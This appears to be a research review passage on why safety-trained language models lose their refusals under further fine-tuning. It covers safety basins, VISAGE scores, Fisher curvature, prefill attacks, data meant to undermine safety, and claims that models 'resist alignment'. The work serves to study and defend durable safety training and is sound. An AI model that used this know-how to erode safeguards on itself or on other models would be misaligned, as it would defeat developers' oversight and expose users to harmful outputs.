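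They also solved a simple case exactly. A two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but it also lets noise in the weights reach the output. If the noise on each weight has variance γ², this adds 2dγ²σ to the error, so a feature weaker than 2dγ² increases the error overall once noise is added. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Long pretraining adds many weak features that are useful but easily damaged by noise.

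Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the learning rate is a cause as well as the amount of data. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining proceeds, which cools the network and lets it settle where the loss is steeper. Two of the models they studied, with 3 and 8 billion weights, were trained at a constant learning rate until a final decay. Their sensitivity to noise stayed level while the rate was constant and rose sharply during the decay. In the smaller model, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same time.

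The timing is good evidence, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove causation. It also does not explain why sensitivity still grew with the amount of data in the small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues, where every model finished at a learning rate of zero. One possible reason is that a longer run with the same shape of schedule spends more steps at low learning rates. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests the most direct remedy, skipping the decay, and reports that it improves later fine-tuning.

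Rofin and colleagues also found that the learning rate during fine-tuning affects forgetting. In four models with about a billion weights each, they compared runs that had reached the same training loss on the new data. Runs with higher learning rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had moved farther from those of the original model.

### Does learning easily mean forgetting easily?

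In the first section, the same tilt raised the old loss a hundred times as much in the wide basin as in the narrow one. But the result depends on when fine-tuning stops. Suppose a single weight w starts at the minimum of the old loss, and the new loss is −w, so increasing w reduces it. In the first row of the table, the new loss has a coefficient of 0.1 and training continues to the new minimum. In the second row, training stops once the new loss has fallen by 0.1.

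| Rise in the old loss | Curvature 1 | Curvature 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same pressure from the new data | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Same amount learned | 0.005 | 0.5 |

If new data exerts the same pressure along both directions, the model forgets a hundred times as much along the flat direction as along the steep one, but it also learns a hundred times as much. If it must learn the same amount along each, it forgets a hundred times as much along the steep direction. The same checkpoint can therefore look fragile in one experiment and robust in another.

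In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of comparison on language models. They pretrained with an optimiser that computes the gradient a short distance uphill from the current weights, then uses it to update the current weights, which steers training toward flatter regions. In models with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the standard optimiser at the same loss on the code. Higher learning rates and a shorter final decay of the learning rate during pretraining also reduced this increase, even where they made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning.

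In a model with a billion weights, a final stage of training with the new optimiser also reduced forgetting by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and by 35 per cent after fine-tuning on instruction-following data. It did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on text about music.

Watts and colleagues also checked the explanation. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the old loss should rise by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of curvatures. This estimate was usually too high, and was less accurate after longer pretraining and at higher fine-tuning learning rates. The flatter models did have lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. But calculating that direction requires the fine-tuned weights, so the estimate can be used to explain forgetting afterwards but not to predict it.

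Other evidence suggests that learning and retention are not simply opposites. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) compared parts of a transformer on artificial tasks involving either facts or procedures. The parts that learned new material least easily were not reliably the best at preserving old skills, so a single score for adaptability would not show both how easily a part learns and how well it retains.

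None of these studies directly tests whether an adaptable checkpoint loses a particular wanted behaviour more easily. Watts and colleagues come closest, but they measured forgetting by the pretraining loss and general benchmarks, which might hardly change if a model lost one specific behaviour. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), models of up to 4 billion weights learned new tasks better after pretraining with stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. One of those tasks was safety training, but Han and colleagues measured how well the models learned it, not how long it lasted. For a direct test, researchers would have to teach several checkpoints the same behaviour equally well, fine-tune them all to the same loss on a new task, and measure how much of the behaviour remained.

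The result would also depend on the new data. A flatter checkpoint may be able to learn data unrelated to the behaviour without losing that behaviour. But if the data contain examples of the opposite behaviour, a model cannot fit them without giving up the old behaviour on similar inputs, however flat the landscape around it.

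## Safety-trained language models under further fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, usually in a separate stage after pretraining called safety training or alignment. Later fine-tuning often weakens these refusals, even when the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 100 ordinary instructions with harmless answers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. Afterwards, it gave unsafe answers to 59.6 per cent of those requests.

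Researchers call the share of harmful requests that a model answers the attack success rate, and they usually use another language model to judge the answers. Several groups have tried to explain why models refuse less after fine-tuning by mapping how refusals depend on the weights. These maps would be most useful if researchers could use them to predict, before any fine-tuning, which models will keep refusing.

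### The safety basin

In 2024, Sheng Yun Peng and colleagues moved the weights of safety-trained models by increasing distances in random directions and tested the models' refusals at each distance. Refusals survived small displacements but collapsed beyond a certain radius. They called the region where refusals held the safety basin. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, describe the drop at its edge as a step, with very little gradual decline.

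A safety basin differs from a basin of the training loss because its height is the attack success rate. Training pushes the weights back toward the minimum of a training-loss basin, but when a developer fine-tunes a model on mathematics problems, nothing pushes the weights back toward refusal. The radius of a safety basin therefore measures how far the weights can move before they leave the basin, not how long they take to leave it.

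The VISAGE score reduces this map to one number. If S(α) is the attack success rate, in per cent, after a displacement of α, then

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)],

where the average covers many random directions and all displacements between −a and a. With a = 0.5, a model that refuses everything out to a distance of 0.3 and nothing beyond it scores 60. (The formula that Bach and colleagues print also leaves out displacements at which every attack succeeds. Taken literally, that would give this model a score of 100, and a basin half as wide would score the same.)

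*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) used VISAGE to compare ways of protecting refusals in Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned the model on Dolly, 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to some of the weight matrices. After fine-tuning, their own method changes the weights to raise the loss on harmful text while barely affecting the loss on ordinary data, so the weights change most in directions where the ordinary loss is flat. Vaccine and SaLoRA are earlier protective methods.

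| Method | Harmful responses | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 |

VISAGE scores differ partly because the models differ in safety before their weights are perturbed. The score is an average that includes very small displacements, where a model that already gives unsafe answers does badly. But SaLoRA and the curvature-aware method have similar rates of harmful responses and very different VISAGE scores, so the score also reflects the width of the basin.

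The paper's two robustness tests did not measure whether that width protects a model against more fine-tuning. They used random weight changes and an attack that supplies the first words of the model's answer. The attack still succeeded 63 per cent of the time on a repaired Llama 3.1, compared with 78.4 per cent after plain LoRA.

The 2025 paper also shows how a landscape comparison can miss a large change in behaviour. In Qwen 2.5, the losses on individual harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.994, yet harmful responses rose from 0 to 24.7 per cent. Bach and colleagues conclude that the safety behaviour remains in a less influential part of weight space. A simpler explanation is that a model's loss on a harmful prompt poorly predicts whether the model will refuse it.

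### Does a wide basin predict durable refusals?

Bach and colleagues (2026) measured VISAGE before and after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples from Dolly. They chose the examples either at random or by selecting those with medium-sized gradients, a method they recommend for preserving safety.

| Model | Stage | VISAGE | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 2.1% |
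| | After, middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| | After, random examples | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before fine-tuning | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| | After, middling gradients | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| | After, random examples | 52.8 | 9.8% |

Within each model, the attack success rate is higher when the score is lower. But each row compares two measurements of the same model at the same moment, and one is partly derived from the other. A prediction would have to use the score from before fine-tuning. That score suggested Qwen would keep more of its refusals than Llama, but with random examples, Qwen's attack success rate rose by 10.6 points and Llama's by 6.6.

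Two models are too few to settle the question, especially since Bach and colleagues set the range of displacements separately for each model. Comparing scores between papers is even less reliable. Qwen 2.5 scored 57.0 after fine-tuning on Dolly in the 2026 paper and 21.1 in the 2025 paper, but the two papers used different amounts of data and training methods.

### Why random directions mislead

Fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction. Guo and colleagues use a local formula for the damage that takes direction into account:

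D ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

Δ is the change in the weights, and D is the divergence between the model's original answers to harmful requests and its new ones. F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of those answers respond to changes in the weights. It plays the part of curvature here. If the weights move by x₁ and x₂ along two directions with curvatures f₁ and f₂, then

D ≈ ½(f₁x₁² + f₂x₂²).

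Suppose the first direction is the sensitive one, the second has a curvature of 0.01, and every update has a total length of 1.

| Curvature of the sensitive direction | Movement along it | D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

If the model was almost certain to refuse at first, a D of 0.5 means its probability of refusing has fallen to about 61 per cent. The update in the second row is almost entirely in the insensitive direction, but its small component in the sensitive direction causes 99 per cent of the damage. Flattening the sensitive direction a hundredfold nearly removes that damage, but an update that moves ten times as far along the flattened direction causes it again.

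Suppose there are a million directions, one with a curvature of 100 and the rest with a curvature of 0.01. A random displacement of length 1 has, on average, only a millionth of its squared length along the sensitive direction. That direction adds 0.00005 to D, while all the others together add 0.005. The formula therefore gives a D of 0.5 at a distance of about 10 for random displacements, but at 0.1 for a displacement along the sensitive direction.

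A map drawn from random directions would therefore make the basin look a hundred times wider than it is in the sensitive direction. Making that direction ten times steeper would shrink the apparent radius by only about 4 per cent. Sampling more random directions does not help, because nearly all of them miss the sensitive one.

### The narrow basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far they could move three models in two specific directions before safety broke down. The alignment direction runs from the base model to its safety-trained version. The harmful direction is the one in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights. (The inequality in their printed definition of tolerated displacement is reversed.)

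| Tolerated displacement | Llama 2 | Qwen 2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment direction | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |
| Ratio | 13 | 44 | 67 |

These ratios are good evidence that no single radius describes the safe region. Yang and colleagues also treat movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as the main source of danger, on the evidence that the harmful direction is nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about 0.0006. But almost any two directions are close to perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. Random directions have a cosine of about 0.0085 with the alignment direction, and the safety-basin experiments found that models tolerate random displacements fairly well.

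The protective method adds a penalty during fine-tuning for movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on news-classification data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful, the penalty lowered the rate of harmful responses from 17.6 to 4.0 per cent, at the same accuracy on the news task. However, if the alignment direction is a single line through weight space, nearly all movement is perpendicular to it, so the penalty may work mainly by keeping the weights close to where they started.

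In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved a safety-trained model farther along the tolerant direction before any fine-tuning. They took the weight change from safety training, kept only its few strongest components, and added an enlarged copy of these to the model. In a version of Llama 2, this reduced the attack success rate from 52 to 7 per cent after fine-tuning on Dolly, and from 11 per cent to zero after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

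They also mapped the attack success rate using the direction of fine-tuning as one axis. On this map, the original model lay in a narrow valley close to the unsafe region, and the modified model lay on a broad flat area. Such a map is more relevant than one drawn from random directions, but researchers can draw it only after fine-tuning. In a Llama 2 model with less safety training, however, the extra movement raised the attack success rate from 69.3 to 81.3 per cent after fine-tuning on data meant to undermine safety.

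### Curvature before and after refusals collapse

Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the original Llama 3.1, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. The strongest direction in each matrix accounted for 49 per cent of the total sensitivity across the top 64 directions, compared with 27 per cent when they used science questions instead.

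They then trained the model on 10,000 more examples of refusals, which lowered the largest curvatures by a factor of about 100 in most layers. According to the local formula, this should have made refusals much more durable if later updates moved equally far along the sensitive directions. But the low curvature at the starting point evidently did not protect the model, because its attack success rate rose from 0 to 59.6 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

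After that fine-tuning, the largest curvature in a matrix near the model's output had risen 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold in a model trained on science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns recognition into refusal.

The curvature estimate itself may produce some of this pattern. It averages the squared gradient of the refusal's log-probability. If p is the probability of refusing and a single score controls it, that gradient is proportional to 1 − p. The value of (1 − p)² is 0.0001 for a model that refuses 99 per cent of the time and 0.25 for one that refuses half the time. Safety training would therefore shrink the estimate and the loss of refusals would raise it, even if the score remained equally sensitive to the weights. The 11.2-fold rise could be a result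 of the collapse rather than its cause.

Guo and colleagues looked for the cause by copying internal activity from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. But that output almost completely determines the model's next word, so the figure would be close to 100 per cent wherever in the network the damage began.

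The recovery experiments are better evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of the safety training in place. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the model's answer with a standard apology reduced the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent without changing the weights.

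### Abrupt collapse and gradual decline

How quickly the models lost their safety behavior depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with training all the weights, using general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Both models in the table had been trained on the 10,000 extra refusals.

| Attack success rate | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
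|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all weights | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 0% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The pattern under full fine-tuning has been likened to a phase transition, but the evidence is weak because no dataset smaller than 100 examples was tested. A steady rise over the first 100 examples followed by a plateau would give the same numbers.

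Full fine-tuning also damaged the models' general abilities much more. Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63 to 47 per cent after 100 examples and to 28 per cent after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The collapse in Llama's refusals is therefore hard to separate from its general loss of ability. Qwen gives a cleaner comparison because its refusals collapsed after 100 examples while its knowledge score fell only from 74 to 69 per cent.

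A sudden jump in the attack success rate could come from a smooth change inside the model. Suppose a model refuses whenever its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying, and each training example lowers the refusal score by 0.1. If refusal leads by 5 on every harmful request, the model keeps refusing all of them for 50 examples, then stops refusing any. If the lead is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across requests, the refusals disappear gradually over 100 examples. A sharp edge to the safety basin could arise in the same way. Measuring the lead at many points during fine-tuning would distinguish this threshold effect from a sudden change inside the model.

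In image generators, how well safety survives fine-tuning varies widely with the safety method. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 ways of making the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion safer. After the same full fine-tuning on harmless images, robustness scores ranged from 0.149 to 0.980. With LoRA, six methods scored higher than with full fine-tuning, four scored lower and one scored the same. By the printed formula, a model whose safety did not change would score 0.5, so the rankings are more reliable than the values. Image generators differ from language models, but these results are a further reason not to expect a universal pattern of collapse.

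### Does more safety training make refusals last longer?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that more safety training can make a model lose its safety faster under further fine-tuning. They describe language models as elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. In the main experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, declined faster and ended up less safe. An experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

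The speed of the decline is weak evidence on its own, because a model that starts higher has more room to fall. The lower endpoint is stronger evidence, because the higher start does not explain it as easily.

Their theory does not clearly predict it, however. They treat a model as a program that compresses all its training data, and they compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. New data stretch every spring, with

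size of dataset × change in fit to that dataset = the same constant for all.

The theorem implies that if the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. This would explain why safety training is fragile. But it also implies that the fit to a larger safety dataset should change less, and the experiments found the opposite. The theorem also assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data out of the loss, so they don't contribute to the gradient.

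Perin and colleagues report the opposite effect. They gave Llama 2 between 22,500 and 65,600 examples of safety training, then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. The attack success rate afterwards was 33 per cent with the least safety data and 15 per cent with the most. Elsewhere, the paper gives 47 and 11 per cent for what appear to be the same two cases. Guo and colleagues' results allow a third comparison, between 256 and 10,000 extra refusals.

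| Study | Models | Further training data | Measure | Effect of more safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B | Unsafe answers | Average safety score | Faster decline, lower final score |
| Perin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, general instructions, data meant to undermine safety | Attack success rate | Lower in four of six comparisons |
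| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 general instructions from Alpaca or Dolly | Attack success rate | Lower in all four comparisons |

The results probably differ mainly because the studies used different fine-tuning data. Ji and colleagues trained on examples that directly contradicted the safety training, while most of the other comparisons used unrelated data. This does not fully explain the difference, because data meant to undermine safety gave mixed results in the second study. With more safety training, the attack success rate after this fine-tuning rose from 69.3 to 84.3 per cent in Llama 2 but fell from 48.3 to 36.6 per cent in Mistral.

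The effect of extra safety data may vary with the amount, even for one kind of fine-tuning. In all four comparisons by Guo and colleagues, models with 256 extra refusals had higher attack success rates than models with none. With 10,000 extra refusals, the rate was lower than with none in three of the four comparisons. Researchers who tested only small amounts could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who tested large amounts.

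The variety of safety data may matter as well as its quantity. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides the change in a model's alignment during fine-tuning into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's earlier training. In this theory, the rebound is stronger when earlier training has left the model with a narrower distribution of answers, so the paper recommends diverse safety data. Training on ten thousand similar refusals could therefore produce less durable alignment than training on a smaller but more varied set. The paper also suggests that truly durable alignment would probably involve changes too broad for its theory to describe.

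### Post-training as crystallisation

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) compares the changes in a language model after pretraining to crystallisation. It proposes ways to detect transitions between phases and applies these methods to a range of random tasks. It presents crystallisation as one of several physical frameworks that alignment research could borrow.

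A liquid usually crystallises by nucleation, the droplet mechanism that the p-spin glass lacks. Creating the surface of a small crystal seed costs energy, while its interior releases energy. For a spherical seed of radius r, the change in free energy is

ΔF = 4πγr² − (4/3)πgr³,

where γ is the cost per unit of surface and g is the gain per unit of volume. Seeds smaller than r = 2γ/g tend to shrink, and larger ones tend to grow. A liquid can therefore remain metastable below its freezing point until a large enough seed appears.

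If safety training produced refusal by nucleation, as in a first-order phase transition, refusal would begin in a few contexts and spread only after passing a critical size. The time before this change would vary between runs with the same settings. Once established, refusal would also survive some weakening of the training pressure that produced it.

It is unclear what in a neural network would correspond to the surface of a seed. An abrupt change in answers during post-training would fit both the crystallisation picture and the threshold effect described above. Random waiting times and hysteresis would be more specific evidence for nucleation.

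### Experiments without a temperature axis

Most of these studies perturb the weights or fine-tune the model and then count unsafe answers. They do not estimate the free energy of the region of weight space where the model refuses, and few vary the strength of the training noise.

These studies vary the learning rate, which is the closest they come to testing the effect of noise. Yang and colleagues found that their penalty kept harmful responses low over a wider range of learning rates than two competing methods did. Perin and colleagues found that the extra movement they applied gave no benefit at the highest learning rate they tried on mathematics problems. But a higher learning rate also moves the weights farther in the same number of steps, so neither result isolates the effect of noise.

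A cleaner experiment would fine-tune copies of one model on the same data with several batch sizes and learning rates, and record when each copy loses its refusals. Three results would point to different causes:

- If a loss barrier protects the refusals, the logarithm of the survival time should rise roughly in a straight line with batch size divided by learning rate.
- If entropic confinement protects them against a downhill pull from the new data, weaker noise could make them easier to lose.
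- If the new data simply push the weights downhill and away from refusal, the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate should be about the same in every run.

In the third case, the linear-response formula could give some advance warning. The experiment would also need frequent tests early in fine-tuning, because in the runs where Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, most of the loss had already occurred by the first test.
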